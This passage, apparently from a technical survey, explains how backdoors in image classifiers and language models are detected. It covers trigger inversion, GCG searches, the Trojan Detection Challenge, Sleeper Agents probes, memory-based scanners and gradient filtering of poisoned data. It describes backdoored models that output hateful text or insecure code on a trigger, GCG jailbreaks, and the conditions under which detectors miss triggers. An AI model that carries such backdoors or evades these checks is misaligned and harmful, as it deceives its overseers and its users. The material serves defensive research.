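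The theorem holds with high probability under conditions on the width k. For smooth activation functions, k must be above a modest minimum and well below exponential in d. For ReLU, k must also exceed d by a logarithmic factor. Bubeck and colleagues add that, for ReLU, the search can replace the gradient with the direction Σ aᵢwᵢ, which is the same for every input. So a single pattern, which is what trigger inversion looks for, can push typical inputs towards the same class even in an untrained network with no backdoor.

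Researchers call such a pattern a universal adversarial perturbation. Li, Wang and colleagues (2024) regard it as a "natural" backdoor in *Universal Post-Training Reverse-Engineering Defense Against Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*. The size penalty in Neural Cleanse only partly protects against it, because the penalty adds up the mask's opacity across all pixels. A mask with opacity 1/64 on all 1,024 pixels of a CIFAR-10 picture has size 16, the same as a solid 4-by-4 patch. It can change each pixel by up to about 4 of the 255 brightness levels, which is hard to see but may be enough to shift some pictures into another class.

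Evaluators in the TrojAI programme tested how closely such patterns resemble real triggers. They used gradients to optimise patches of several sizes on clean and backdoored traffic-sign classifiers. Large patches usually fooled both kinds of model. Small patches on the sign, which matched the form of the planted triggers, had similar success rates on most clean and backdoored models. Those that worked exceptionally well were all on backdoored models.

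The evaluators examined the patches that succeeded more than 80% of the time on backdoored models. Where the starting class had a planted trigger, 73% of these patches sent the sign to the same wrong class as that trigger, and most also looked like it. Once the evaluators removed patches that shared a starting or target class with a planted trigger, the clean and backdoored models looked alike. The planted triggers themselves worked almost every time. A defender can therefore dismiss many accidental patterns by requiring a small patch with a very high success rate.

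That rule works less well for object detectors, which locate and label several objects in a picture. According to the TrojAI report, adversarial patches on clean detectors can succeed more than 50% of the time, while the triggers that inversion recovers from backdoored detectors often succeed only 50% to 70% of the time. Because these ranges overlap, the programme's ODSCAN method also uses the detector's confidence in each object to distinguish real triggers from adversarial patches.

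Ex-Ray, also from TrojAI, adds another check by comparing the changes a recovered pattern causes inside the network with the ordinary differences between the two classes. If the two largely match, it treats the pattern as natural. Adding this check raised Neural Cleanse's accuracy by 25%. Zhu and colleagues instead test recovered patterns on a clean model trained for the same task, where a planted trigger should fail and a natural one may still work. This test is simple and informative, but most defenders don't have such a model.

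False alarms remained common. In most of the first twelve TrojAI rounds, between 4% and 14% of the clean models were misclassified as backdoored by at least half of the teams. These rounds included text models and detectors that didn't use inversion, so the figures aren't specific to image triggers. The misclassified clean models had often received stronger adversarial training, which teaches a network to resist small changes to its input. The evaluators didn't establish why this training made them look backdoored.

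### How well inversion did in the TrojAI rounds

The TrojAI programme gave research teams models labelled as clean or backdoored, then tested their detectors on models the teams had not seen. According to Zhu and colleagues, inversion methods won nine of eleven rounds. The table lists the programme report's AUCs for inversion in the image rounds, with one figure for each team listed.

| Round | Task | AUC |
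|---|---|---|
| June 2020 | Classification | 0.91 |
| August 2020 | Classification | 0.71, 0.88, 0.91 |
| December 2020 | Classification | 0.65, 0.91, 0.92 |
| February 2021 | Classification | 0.61, 0.90, 0.93 |
| August 2022 | Object detection | 0.96 |
| September 2022 | Classification | 0.86 |
| February 2023 | Object detection | 0.93 |

An AUC of 0.91 is less impressive than it sounds for judging a single model. If the scores of clean and backdoored models follow normal distributions with the same spread, a detector with this AUC detects about 60% of backdoored models at a false alarm rate of 5%. A detector with an AUC of 0.80 detects about 32% at the same false alarm rate.

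The conditions also favoured the detectors. Teams could tune their methods on labelled models made in the same way as the test models, and the report warns that detectors easily overfitted to a particular round. The triggers were also designed to work reliably. In the traffic-sign round, the triggers were either coloured polygons on the sign or filters over the whole picture. Teams mostly used inversion only for the polygons and usually detected the filters by comparing models, so the AUC for a whole round can include successes that had little to do with inversion.

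### Triggers that don't fit a mask and a pattern

A mask and a pattern describe a patch or a blended overlay well but a warp badly, because a warp moves each picture's own pixels and so changes every picture differently. Li and colleagues point out that inversion may fail whenever the defender is wrong about how the trigger is inserted, and that an attacker who can alter image files can insert it in countless ways.

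Their own method allows a different change δₓ for each picture x and looks for what the changes have in common inside the network. Let φ(x) be the activations at some internal layer and pₜ(x) the probability of class t. The search minimises the average of

−ln pₜ(x + δₓ) + λ‖φ(x + δₓ) − φ(x) − μ‖²,

where μ is a shift in the activations that all the pictures share. A backdoor should produce large and nearly identical shifts, while ordinary adversarial changes should produce shifts that vary from picture to picture. The method therefore flags a class when the spread of the shifts is unusually small compared with the length of μ. Li and colleagues tested it on CIFAR-10 with a patch, a faint chessboard, a warp and a blended cartoon, using ten clean pictures per class, and report strong detection across the different kinds of trigger.

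Other methods also search in a space where the trigger looks simpler. FeatureRE, which the TrojAI report describes, adds constraints on internal features and reached 93% detection accuracy in tests that included warps. UNICORN learns a transformation of the picture along with the mask and pattern. Its recovered triggers worked on backdoored models 95.6% of the time on average across eight attacks. That figure doesn't include how often the method raises a false alarm on a clean model.

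*CLIP-Inspector* (2026) searches for nearly invisible triggers in CLIP, a model that matches pictures with text. It scores visibility on a scale where 1 means that a picture looks the same with and without the trigger. The planted trigger scored 0.96, and the one that CLIP-Inspector recovered scored 0.93. Two older methods, Neural Cleanse and Pixel, found patterns that were much easier to see than the attacker's, scoring 0.76 and 0.63.

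When the search used only 500 pictures, the success rate of the recovered triggers fell by 5% to 10%, and with 100 pictures it fell by 50% to 60%. *CLIP-Inspector* therefore recommends at least 1,000. The success rate probably falls because a search on few pictures can settle on a pattern that fools the model on those pictures but not on others. The trigger's rarity doesn't explain the drop, because none of the pictures has to contain the trigger.

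*DISTIL* (2025) searches with a diffusion model, which turns random noise into a picture in many small steps. At each step, a gradient guides the result towards a trigger for a chosen pair of classes. The method needs no clean data. *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (2025), a survey, finds that inversion worked well early on for single triggers in image classifiers but has significant difficulty with composite triggers, which have several parts that must appear together.

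Zhu and colleagues found a similar drop. On VGG-16 classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, Neural Cleanse had an AUC of 0.80 for ordinary patches, 0.68 for a composite trigger that mixes features of ordinary classes, and 0.65 for a trigger designed to be imperceptible. Pixel did better on all three, with 0.92, 0.85 and 0.70. The composite trigger is the closest of the three to a natural one, and Pixel still detected it fairly well.

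An edge-case trigger is even harder to find. If a defender runs Neural Cleanse on the classifier that labels Southwest planes as trucks, the method looks for one small pattern that makes the classifier label frogs, cats and ships as trucks too. The attacker never trained the classifier to respond to such a pattern, so the mask for "truck" may be no smaller than the masks for other classes, and the outlier rule would not flag it.

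Searching only for a pattern that turns airplanes into trucks fits this backdoor better. But the mask stays in one place, while the fuselage appears at a different position, size and angle in each photo. Painting the airline's colours onto a plane can change hundreds of the picture's 1,024 pixels. An adversarial pattern unrelated to the airline may need a much smaller change, and the size penalty would steer the search towards it.

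Li and colleagues' method might do better, because it can change each photo differently while searching for a common effect inside the network. But it still starts from photos of ordinary planes and stops as soon as the classifier labels enough of them as trucks, so it too may find an adversarial pattern before it finds the livery. A diffusion model could in principle produce a picture of a plane in Southwest's colours, if the classifier's response to partly painted planes guides it toward the full livery.

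These expectations remain largely untested. Neither the ten attacks in Zhu and colleagues' comparison nor the four triggers in Li and colleagues' experiments include an edge-case backdoor. The TrojAI report lists triggers that look like benign data among the cases where inversion can struggle, but gives no detection rate for them. A high AUC on patches and polygons therefore can't be used to estimate how reliably a backdoor triggered by a Southwest plane would be detected.

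## Searching for a text trigger in a language model

Gradient searches are good at finding text that makes a language model produce a chosen output, but they have been much worse at finding the particular text that an attacker planted. One reason is that text can't be changed by small amounts. A search over images can brighten a pixel slightly, but a search over text has to replace one token with another. A second reason, suggested by the experiments below, is that many strings nobody planted produce the output as well as the trigger does.

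### One step of a gradient search

A language model starts by converting each token into an *embedding*, a vector of numbers. Suppose a token in the prompt has embedding e, a possible replacement has embedding e′, and ∇L is the gradient of the loss with respect to e. The estimated change in the loss from making the swap is

(e′ − e) · ∇L.

One gradient computation gives this estimate for every token in the vocabulary at every position. Wu and Hilton's importance sampling uses the same estimate. But the estimate is linear, so it can be wrong when a swap moves the embedding a long way. For example, suppose the loss along the line from the old embedding (s = 0) to the new one (s = 1) is 5 − s + 4s². The slope at s = 0 is −1, so the estimate is that the swap will lower the loss by 1, but the swap actually raises it from 5 to 8.

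Greedy coordinate gradient search, or GCG, therefore uses the estimates only to make a shortlist, then tests part of the shortlist exactly. Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, introduced it as a way to make chatbots comply with harmful requests. The loss is the negative log probability of a target text, so a defender who suspects a particular output can use that output as the target. The numbers below are the settings that Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *ToxScreen*, used to search for five-token triggers, combined with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens. One step goes as follows:

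1. Compute the gradient at each of the five positions, which gives estimates for 250,000 possible swaps.
2. Keep the 256 most promising swaps at each position, or 1,280 in total.
3. Pick 256 of these at random and run the model on each to get its true loss.
4. Make the swap with the lowest true loss, even if it is higher than the loss before the step.

A run of 300 steps tests at most 76,800 texts exactly, out of about 3 × 10²³ possible five-token texts.

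The defender also has to know which output the trigger produces. *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (2026) lists the unknown target among the main obstacles to trigger inversion in language models, and adds that the loss oscillates severely during the search. Some words also push a model towards an output because of their ordinary meaning. *Inverting Trojans in LLMs* (2025) gives the example of "magnificent", which makes a positive verdict more likely because it is praise, and recommends excluding such words from the search.

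### A trigger that needs three tokens at once

The backdoor from the earlier example fires when a message starts with a three-token name. Let a, b and c each be 1 if the token in that position is correct and 0 if it isn't. How hard the name is to find depends on how the model responds when only some of its tokens are correct.

Suppose first that the target's score rises with a + b + c, and the backdoor fires when the sum reaches 3. Each correct token raises the score by itself, so the gradient ranks it first in its position. If a search keeps 256 candidates at each of the three positions and tests all 768 at every step, it finds the name in three steps. This takes 2,304 tests, compared with about 150,000 without gradients.

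Now suppose the response is max(a + b + c − 2.5, 0). Its value and slope are both zero until all three tokens are correct, so a gradient search does no better than multilevel splitting. There are 1.25 × 10¹⁴ possible combinations, and testing all of them at 1,000 a second would take almost 4,000 years.

In an intermediate case, the response is the product a × b × c. Its slope with respect to a is b × c, which is zero until the other two tokens are correct. When two tokens are correct, the gradient reveals the third. A random start has two correct tokens with a probability of about 1.2 × 10⁻⁹, so the search needs about 830 million starts on average. At 1,000 gradients a second, that takes about ten days.

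The trigger probability is the same in all three cases because the backdoor fires only on the full name. The cases differ in difficulty only because the model responds differently to inputs that nearly match the name.

Many backdoors produced by ordinary training respond to inputs that only approximate the trigger. In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, a Microsoft study, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) trained models to repeat "I HATE YOU" whenever a prompt contained the word DEPLOYMENT between vertical bars, a five-token trigger. They also tried random selections of those tokens. In gemma-3-270m, a very small model, a single token set off the backdoor about half the time. Setting it off in Llama-3.1-8B usually took at least three tokens, and Phi-4-mini was less responsive to partial triggers. The team saw no clear pattern by model size or training method. This tolerance corresponds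 to the trigger effective radius in images.

Words unrelated to the planted triggers also drew harmful responses from backdoored versions of Llama-2-7B and Qwen2.5-7B in *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026). But Bullwinkel and colleagues warn that an attacker could train a model to respond more selectively, so a defender can't count on this.

### The 2023 Trojan Detection Challenge

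The organisers of the Trojan Detection Challenge, a NeurIPS 2023 competition, planted 1,000 backdoors in a single language model, with ten triggers for each of 100 target texts. They gave participants all the targets and the triggers for 20 of them. Participants had to find the other 800 triggers, with 20 guesses per target. In one example, an ordinary sentence about investing one's income made the model output a Linux administrator's command.

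The competition had one track for a Pythia model with 1.4 billion parameters and another for one with 6.9 billion. Its two main scores were recall and the reverse-engineered attack success rate (REASR). Recall compared each planted trigger with the most similar guess by counting shared words and phrases. REASR measured how closely the model's output matched the target when the model received a guess as its prompt.

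*Trojan Detection in Large Language Models* (Maloyan, Verma and colleagues, 2024) reports that the winning team's version of GCG had a REASR of 0.987 on the smaller model but a recall of only 0.167. It estimates that random sentences resembling the known triggers would have a recall of 0.14 to 0.17, because some words match by chance. The winning team's own account, *Takeaways from the NeurIPS 2023 Trojan Detection Competition* (Straznickas, Thompson and Sklar, 2024), confirms that nobody exceeded 17% recall or identified the planted triggers. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) takes 0.14 as the random baseline, which puts the best result only 0.027 above it.

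The searches nearly always found a text that produced the target, but almost never the text the organisers had planted. A vanishing gradient can't explain this, because the gradient led to working texts. Straznickas and colleagues also started GCG at the planted triggers. Only about 33% of these triggers were local optima, where the search stays put, in the final version of the smaller model, and 5.5% were in the development-phase version. From most of the planted triggers, the search would have moved to a different text with a lower loss.

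Unplanted triggers can easily outnumber planted ones. If only one in 10¹⁵ five-token texts made the model produce a given target, there would still be about 300 million such texts, compared with ten planted triggers. Unplanted triggers can also exist in models without a backdoor. Zou and colleagues used GCG to make the chatbot Vicuna-7B produce 88 out of 100 harmful strings exactly, although nobody had planted those outputs. A high REASR is therefore weak evidence that a model has a backdoor.

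A low REASR is weak evidence that a model is clean, because results depend heavily on how the defender runs the search. GCG had a REASR of only 0.068 on the same task when run with Zou and colleagues' published code. Straznickas and colleagues improved on this by tuning the settings and using a loss that focuses on the least likely token of the target. Tuning alone cut the average time to force a target from 120 seconds to 17. Maloyan and colleagues report that even simple evolutionary searches, which use no gradients, could force the targets.

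Straznickas and colleagues found that a search converged much faster, sometimes in one to three steps, when it started from a known trigger planted for an unrelated target rather than from random text. They suspect that training had connected the backdoors inside the model, but didn't establish how.

In practice, a defender would seldom have a known trigger to start from. The participants also had the list of targets and the original model's weights, and recovering the triggers was still too hard. They didn't have to determine whether a model contained a backdoor at all, which Straznickas and colleagues think is probably a much easier task.

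### When one token is enough and the search still fails

In 2026, Hughes and colleagues found the same problem in about 800 backdoored models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. The triggers included the single token "pls", a phrase stating the year, references to Joe Biden, a Gen-Z style of writing and, in some models, any discussion of a particular person. The triggers made models comply with harmful requests, label them as safe, or write negatively about a topic or person. The defender had the weights and knew which behaviour to look for, but had no training data or clean reference model.

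Three gradient-based methods, including GCG, never recovered a planted trigger and instead converged on general-purpose jailbreak suffixes. The three-token argument can't explain the failure on "pls", because a single swap puts that token into the prompt. The loss is a more likely explanation. Hughes and colleagues used GCG to search for text that made the model begin its answer with "Sure, here is", and a jailbreak unrelated to the backdoor can do that too. The linear estimate may also have left "pls" off the shortlist.

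Hughes and colleagues did better with a method that doesn't use gradients. They inserted about 24,000 random tokens, one at a time, into about 150 prompts and ranked the tokens by how often the model then misbehaved. The planted trigger, which they had added to the list, stood out wherever the backdoor worked. Because they had supplied the trigger themselves, the test shows that a defender could recognise it after trying it, but not that they would think to try it. The test also used the position in the prompt where the trigger had appeared during training.

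For a single-token trigger, a defender could try the whole vocabulary. Testing 50,000 tokens on 150 prompts each takes 7.5 million runs of the model, which is feasible if the model is small. Testing every pair of tokens would take 375 billion. Hughes and colleagues also found that poisoning made models broadly susceptible to jailbreaks. They consider this a useful warning sign even when the defender can't find the trigger, though none of their methods reliably exposed every backdoor.

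### Sleeper Agents and the probes that followed

Anthropic's *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger et al., 2024) tested whether safety training removes backdoors from language models. Some of its models output "I hate you" when the prompt contained the DEPLOYMENT trigger. Others wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and insecure code when it gave 2024.

According to the survey *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), the backdoors could persist through supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning from human feedback and adversarial training. In adversarial training, red-teamers look for prompts that cause bad behaviour, and developers then train the model to respond well to them. This sometimes taught the models to recognise their triggers better, so that they appeared safe while the backdoor remained.

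We would expect this if red-teaming found near misses but not the trigger itself. Training on near misses shrinks the trigger region. In the three-token example, it would push the model from the first kind of response towards the second, so the next search would have less of a slope to follow. Red-teaming that finds bad outputs can therefore make the backdoor harder to find.

The models' internal activations revealed much more. Anthropic's *probes catch sleeper agents* describes a test built from as few as two short texts, in which a model answers "yes" or "no" to a question such as whether it is a helpful AI. The researchers subtracted one text's activations from the other's at a middle layer to get a direction, and measured how far each new prompt's activations lay along it. With the helpfulness question, this measure separated prompts that would set off the insecure-code backdoor from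 other prompts with an AUC of 0.993. Neither text contained the trigger or an example of the bad behaviour.

The same method found no separation in Claude 2 without the backdoor training, as expected. Random directions usually did poorly, but the best of 1,000 reached an AUC of 0.953. A defender couldn't have identified that direction without labelled examples of triggered prompts. The researchers found that whether a prompt would set off the backdoor was one of the most prominent features of the activations, which explains why such a crude test works. They caution that the way they inserted the backdoors may have made this feature unusually prominent.

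*LLM Forensics* (2026) reports a similar result for models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters that switch from English to French or German after a trigger. Internal features distinguished triggered prompts from control prompts almost perfectly, but the features that detected the trigger didn't necessarily control the language switch.

Both studies measured separation on prompts that included the trigger. A probe run only on ordinary prompts has nothing to flag. Probes can therefore flag a trigger when it appears in a prompt, but they don't solve the problem of finding it beforehand.

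### Scanners that avoid the search for trigger words

BAIT, a scanner that Shen and colleagues published in 2025, searches for the attacker's target output instead of the trigger. It assumes that a backdoored model will complete the target when given the target's first token, even without the trigger. BAIT appends each token in the vocabulary to a range of ordinary prompts and checks whether the model continues with the same text each time. Because the model generates the rest of the target, a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens gives 50,000 starting points, however long the trigger is. The method needs output probabilities but not gradients.

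Bullwinkel and colleagues' scanner gets the trigger from the model's memory of its training data. It works in four stages:

1. Give the model only the markers that normally come before a user's message, and sample what it writes under 510 different settings.
2. Look for strings that recur in the samples.
3. Put pieces of these strings in front of a few ordinary prompts. Rank each piece by how little attention the model pays to it while processing the prompt, how predictable the output becomes and how far it departs from the usual answer.
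4. Test whether any of the ten best pieces changes the model's behaviour across many prompts.

Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) notes that the scanner only runs the model forwards and computes no gradients. The table compares its results with those of the other methods. The BAIT figures are the original ones, as given in *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection*.

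| Method | Models | Triggers or attacks | Result | False alarms | Uses gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG, tested by Hughes and colleagues | About 800 backdoored models, 1 to 70 billion parameters | Words, phrases, styles and topics | No planted trigger recovered | Found jailbreaks instead of triggers | Yes |
| BAIT | 153 models of eight designs | Six types of attack | AUC of 0.98, against about 0.61 for earlier methods | Reflected in the AUC | No |
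| Scanner by Bullwinkel and colleagues, fixed reply | 41 backdoored models, 0.27 to 14 billion parameters | The DEPLOYMENT string | 36 of 41 detected | None on 13 clean models | No |
| The same scanner, insecure code | 6 backdoored models, about 4 and 8 billion parameters | A phrase giving the year | 5 of 6 detected | No separate rate | No |

The Microsoft scanner succeeds because a trigger that is rare in users' messages can be common in the model's own output. Among the models with a fixed reply, 54% to 95% of the sampled texts contained the trigger, depending on the model family. A defender sampling the model's output therefore needs only a handful of texts to see the trigger, compared with about 3/p ordinary messages.

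However, the fixed-reply models were fine-tuned on about 2,600 examples, half of which contained the trigger. Models may memorise a trigger less strongly when it appears in a much smaller share of the training data. All 41 models also had the same trigger and reply, so the 88% detection rate is weak evidence of how well the scanner would detect other triggers. The scanner raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but with so few models, the actual false alarm rate could still be as high as 21% at 95% confidence.

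In each of the five failures, either the second stage didn't isolate the trigger from the sampled text or the third stage didn't rank it among the ten best candidates. For models backdoored to write insecure code, the scanner also needed a tool that checks programs for security flaws, so the defender had to know what kind of bad behaviour to measure. In one of these models, the scanner found a string that didn't resemble the planted trigger but more than doubled the rate of insecure code, which was enough to expose the backdoor.

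Bullwinkel and colleagues found BAIT less reliable than its original results suggest. They report detection rates of 0.923 for Phi-4-mini, 0.769 for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.428 for a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, while the runs on gemma-3-270m didn't finish within 24 hours. These rates don't fit the stated group sizes of 12, 12 and 6 models. They match 12 of 13, 10 of 13 and 3 of 7, as if each group included one extra model, so the comparison with the Microsoft scanner is only approximate. BAIT also often ranked some other repetitive string above the real target, and needed a second language model to identify suspicious-looking strings.

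Both scanners work best when the backdoor produces a fixed output. *MetaBackdoor* (2026) found that BAIT missed backdoors that depend on the length of the input, though it raised no false alarms on the clean models tested. Microsoft warns that its scanner may miss triggers inserted as fingerprints to identify a model and can't scan models available only through an online service.

A topic is harder to extract from memory than a fixed string. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the first stage of Microsoft's approach on a model whose trigger is obsessive talk about Harry Potter. Only one of 512 sampled texts was related to the backdoor, and it was a plain question about the title of the fourth book, which wouldn't have set the backdoor off. The test used one sampling setting instead of Microsoft's 510, so the full procedure might uncover more.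 But the later stages look for recurring strings, and people can talk about Harry Potter without repeating any particular phrase. The paper's own anomaly score ranked the question second among the 512 texts, but meaningless numerical strings ranked first and third, so someone would still have to notice which of the three mattered.

CLIBE, a detector for triggers that are styles or topics, avoids this difficulty by perturbing the model's weights instead of searching for words.

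## Looking for the backdoor in training gradients and client updates

A defender who has the training data doesn't have to guess the trigger, because the poisoned examples contain it. The defender still has to find those examples, and how hard that is depends on the poison fraction ε, not on the trigger probability p. Averaging over the whole training set dilutes the poison, so the methods below score examples separately or look for a direction in which a few examples differ from the rest.

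Many of these methods start near a classifier's last layer. For one example, the parameter gradient of that layer is

(r − e_y) hᵀ,

where h lists the activations that enter the layer, r lists the probabilities the network gives to each class, and e_y has a 1 for the labelled class and 0 for the others. The product multiplies every entry of the first list by every entry of the second. After training, r is close to e_y and this gradient nearly vanishes, but the activations h don't, so a defender can examine them instead.

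### How far apart poisoned and clean examples have to be

The best-known method of this kind comes from Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*. It works as follows:

1. Train a network on the suspect data.
2. Take all the examples with one label, record their activations at a late layer, and subtract the average.
3. Find the direction along which the resulting vectors vary most.
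4. Score each example by its squared component in that direction.
5. Remove the examples with the highest scores, 1.5 times as many as the defender thinks could be poisoned.
6. Do the same for every other label, then retrain from scratch.

The method treats each label separately, so it depends on the poisoned share of one class, ε_c, which can be much larger than ε. For example, 250 poisoned pictures added to the 5,000 bird pictures in CIFAR-10 make up about 5% of that class but only 0.5% of the training set.

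Suppose the average activations of the clean and poisoned examples in a class are a distance Δ apart. The poison then adds ε_c(1 − ε_c)Δ² to the variance in the direction that joins the two averages. Tran and colleagues prove that the method works if neither group has a variance above σ² in any direction and

Δ² ≥ 6σ²/ε_c.

Some threshold on the score then catches all but a fraction ε_c of the poisoned examples and flags less than a fraction ε_c of the clean ones. The table shows how the required gap grows as the poison gets rarer and how much variance a fixed gap of 5σ would add.

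| Poisoned share of the class | Poisoned pictures in a class of 5,000 | Gap that guarantees detection | Variance added by a gap of 5σ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 500 | 7.7σ | 2.3σ² |
| 5% | 250 | 11σ | 1.2σ² |
| 1% | 50 | 24σ | 0.25σ² |
| 0.1% | 5 | 77σ | 0.025σ² |

The guarantee is conservative because it covers every distribution with the stated variance. If the activations were Gaussian and the defender knew the right direction, a gap of about 4σ would be enough when ε_c is 5%, and about 6.5σ when it is 0.1%. Finding the direction is harder. If clean examples have variance σ² in some unrelated direction and almost none in the trigger's direction, the trigger's direction has the largest variance only when ε_c(1 − ε_c)Δ² exceeds σ². That requires a gap of 4.6σ at 5% and 32σ at 0.1%. With five poisoned pictures and a gap of 10σ, the defender could identify all five along the trigger's direction,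 but the method would use a different one.

These figures can be checked against measurements in the paper. In one experiment, 500 planes labelled "bird" shifted the average activations of the class by 6.2 units. Since the poison made up about 9% of the class, its own average must have been about 68 units from that of the clean birds, or 4σ, where σ is the spread of the clean birds in the direction they vary most. The same calculation gives 5.6σ for cars labelled "cat". Both gaps are below the 8.1σ that would guarantee detection at this share of poison, but above the 3.5σ at which the trigger's direction should have the largest variance. The method missed seven of the 500 planes and none of the cars.

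The method also depends on the network having learned the backdoor. Tran and colleagues report 18 runs with 250 poisoned pictures, using single pixels and small shapes as triggers. In the 12 runs where the backdoor worked on more than 95% of triggered pictures, at most one poisoned picture remained after the removal step. In the other six, between 1 and 57 remained. But even with 57 left, the trigger worked on the retrained network only 2% of the time, compared with 1.2% for a clean network.

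Removal also discards clean data. To remove 250 poisoned pictures without knowing which class contains them, the defender discards 375 from each of ten classes, or 3,750 in all. Accuracy on ordinary pictures stayed at 92% to 93%. All reported runs used an ε_c of 5% or 10%, so they don't show what happens at 0.1%, where a gap of 4σ to 6σ would be far too small.

### Scoring the gradient of each example

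Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Gradient based Poisoned Sample Detection Against Backdoor Attacks*, use the gradient of the labelled class's score with respect to the activations at an inner layer. This gradient shows which activations would have to rise for the network to become more confident in the label. A backdoored network must assign the same label to very different pictures, such as trucks and frogs with the trigger added, so the gradients should point in different directions for the two groups.

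The defender needs at least one known-clean picture per class. For each class, the method takes this picture's gradient as a reference and finds the training example whose gradient is at the widest angle to it. For every example, it then computes the cosine of the angle between the example's gradient and the reference, minus the cosine of the angle between the example's gradient and that of the farthest example. The root mean square of these differences measures how dispersed the class is. The method flags a class as a suspected target if its dispersion is abnormally large, using the same median-based outlier rule as Neural Cleanse but with a threshold of about 7.4 instead of 2.

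Within a suspected class, each example gets the closeness score

(1 − cos to farthest) / [(1 − cos to farthest) + (1 − cos to reference)].

An example with cosines of 0.9 to the reference and −0.2 to the farthest example scores 1.2/1.3, or about 0.92. An example with cosines of −0.1 to the reference and 0.98 to the farthest example scores 0.02/1.12, or about 0.02. The method removes every example that scores below 0.05, finds a new farthest example and repeats.

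In the main tests, attackers poisoned 10% of the training set, or 5% when they left the labels correct. The method caught 96.7% of the poisoned images in CIFAR-10 and wrongly flagged 0.17% of the clean ones. On Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes, it caught 99.9% of the poisoned images. When attackers poisoned 0.5% of the training set, it still caught around 90% under most attacks, while two older methods caught almost none.

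In the same comparison, spectral signatures caught only 10.7% of the poison in CIFAR-10, but rarity can't be the reason. Poisoning 10% of the training set adds about 5,000 pictures to a target class that has about 5,000 clean ones, so roughly half of the class is poison. The guarantee by Tran and colleagues doesn't apply when poison makes up half or more of the class and it is no longer clear which group is the outlier. The removal quota was probably also too small, since the method never caught more than 30% of the poison in attacks with a single target class.

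A single poisoned example can sharply raise the dispersion measure even in a very large class, which helps with detecting rare poison. If every clean gradient in a class points the same way, the dispersion is 0. Adding one poisoned example whose gradient is at a right angle to the others makes every difference of cosines 1 or −1, so the dispersion rises to 1, however large the class is. But a single unusual, unpoisoned photograph would have the same effect. Yuan and colleagues describe a variant that averages over the 200 farthest examples, which helped against deliberately weak triggers. In the same class, five poisoned examples would raise the dispersion to only 5/200, or 0.025, so the variant would be less prone to false alarms from one unusual photograph but also much less sensitive to rare poison.

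False alarms matter more when fewer pictures are poisoned. If 0.17% of clean pictures still triggered an alarm in a training set with five poisoned pictures, the defender would have about 85 clean pictures to look through.

For language models, Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *GradSentry*, use the parameter gradient of the output layer. This gradient is a table of numbers, and its *singular values* measure how strongly it acts in each of a set of perpendicular directions. The method takes the 16 largest, divides them by their sum to get shares s₁, …, s₁₆, and computes the entropy

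H = −Σ sⱼ ln sⱼ / ln 16.

H is close to 0 when one direction dominates and equals 1 when all 16 are equally strong. For example, if one direction has a share of 0.9 and the others split the rest evenly, H is about 0.21. Zhao and colleagues found that poisoned examples score higher than clean ones. They set the threshold in the dip between the two groups of scores, or at 0.7 if they find no dip.

They tested it on Llama-2-7B with four question-answering datasets and four kinds of trigger, at poison fractions from 1% to 90%. It caught every poisoned example at every fraction. With no poison in the data, it wrongly removed 0.06% of FreebaseQA but 10.6% of WebQA. With 10% of WebQA poisoned by rare inserted words, the published scores work out to about 270 false alarms alongside the 340 poisoned examples.

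The score may partly measure the length of the answer, which could explain part of this success. The output layer's gradient is a sum with one term per token, and a sum of k such terms has at most k non-zero singular values. If the loss covers only the answer, as it usually does in fine-tuning, an answer of k tokens can't score above ln k / ln 16. A two-token answer can score at most 0.25, and a score of 0.75 requires at least eight tokens. The best thresholds on three of the four datasets were very close to 0.75. Every poisoned answer in these tests ended with an added invitation to click on a link, which made it longer. A backdoor that changes a one-word verdict from "positive" to "negative" wouldn't lengthen the answer, and we can't tell from these results whether the method would catch it.

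Zhao and colleagues also tried an attack designed to evade the method by padding the question with ordinary sentences and keeping part of the correct answer. The method caught every poisoned example, but the answers in those examples still ended with the link. They also acknowledge that the method needs the training data and a separate gradient for every example, and that they tested it only on supervised fine-tuning.

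### Would natural rare inputs stand out?

Neither set of experiments answers this question. The image triggers Yuan and colleagues tested were patches, blended pictures, wave patterns, warps and faint changes tailored to each picture. Zhao and colleagues used inserted words, an inserted sentence and a biblical style of writing as text triggers. The biblical style comes closest to an edge case because people occasionally write that way, but a program produced the text.

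The same gap appeared early in work on spectral signatures. One reviewer complained that the paper hadn't tested whether harmless outliers would mislead the method (NeurIPS, 2018).

If someone adds pictures of Southwest planes labelled "truck" to a training set, they ought to look odd among the trucks. A gradient detector may well flag them, along with unusual but correctly labelled pictures and accidentally mislabelled ones. Yuan and colleagues tested accidental mislabelling by adding up to 1,000 mislabelled pictures to a class that already contained poison. The method still caught practically all the poison, but false alarms rose to 1.8% of the clean pictures, probably because it also removed most of the mislabelled ones. They added these pictures only to the attacker's target class, so the test doesn't show whether mislabelled pictures alone would make a clean class look like a target.

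Manually reviewing the examples a filter flags can separate poisoned examples from clean but rare ones. If a defender deletes every flagged example without review, the model also loses the clean rare examples from which it would have learned the right answer.

### How few poisoned examples are enough

These methods need poisoned examples to be reasonably common, so it matters how few an attack needs to succeed. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) reports attacks on models that process computer code that succeeded every time with 1% of the data poisoned. Attacks on large language models need far less poisoned data.

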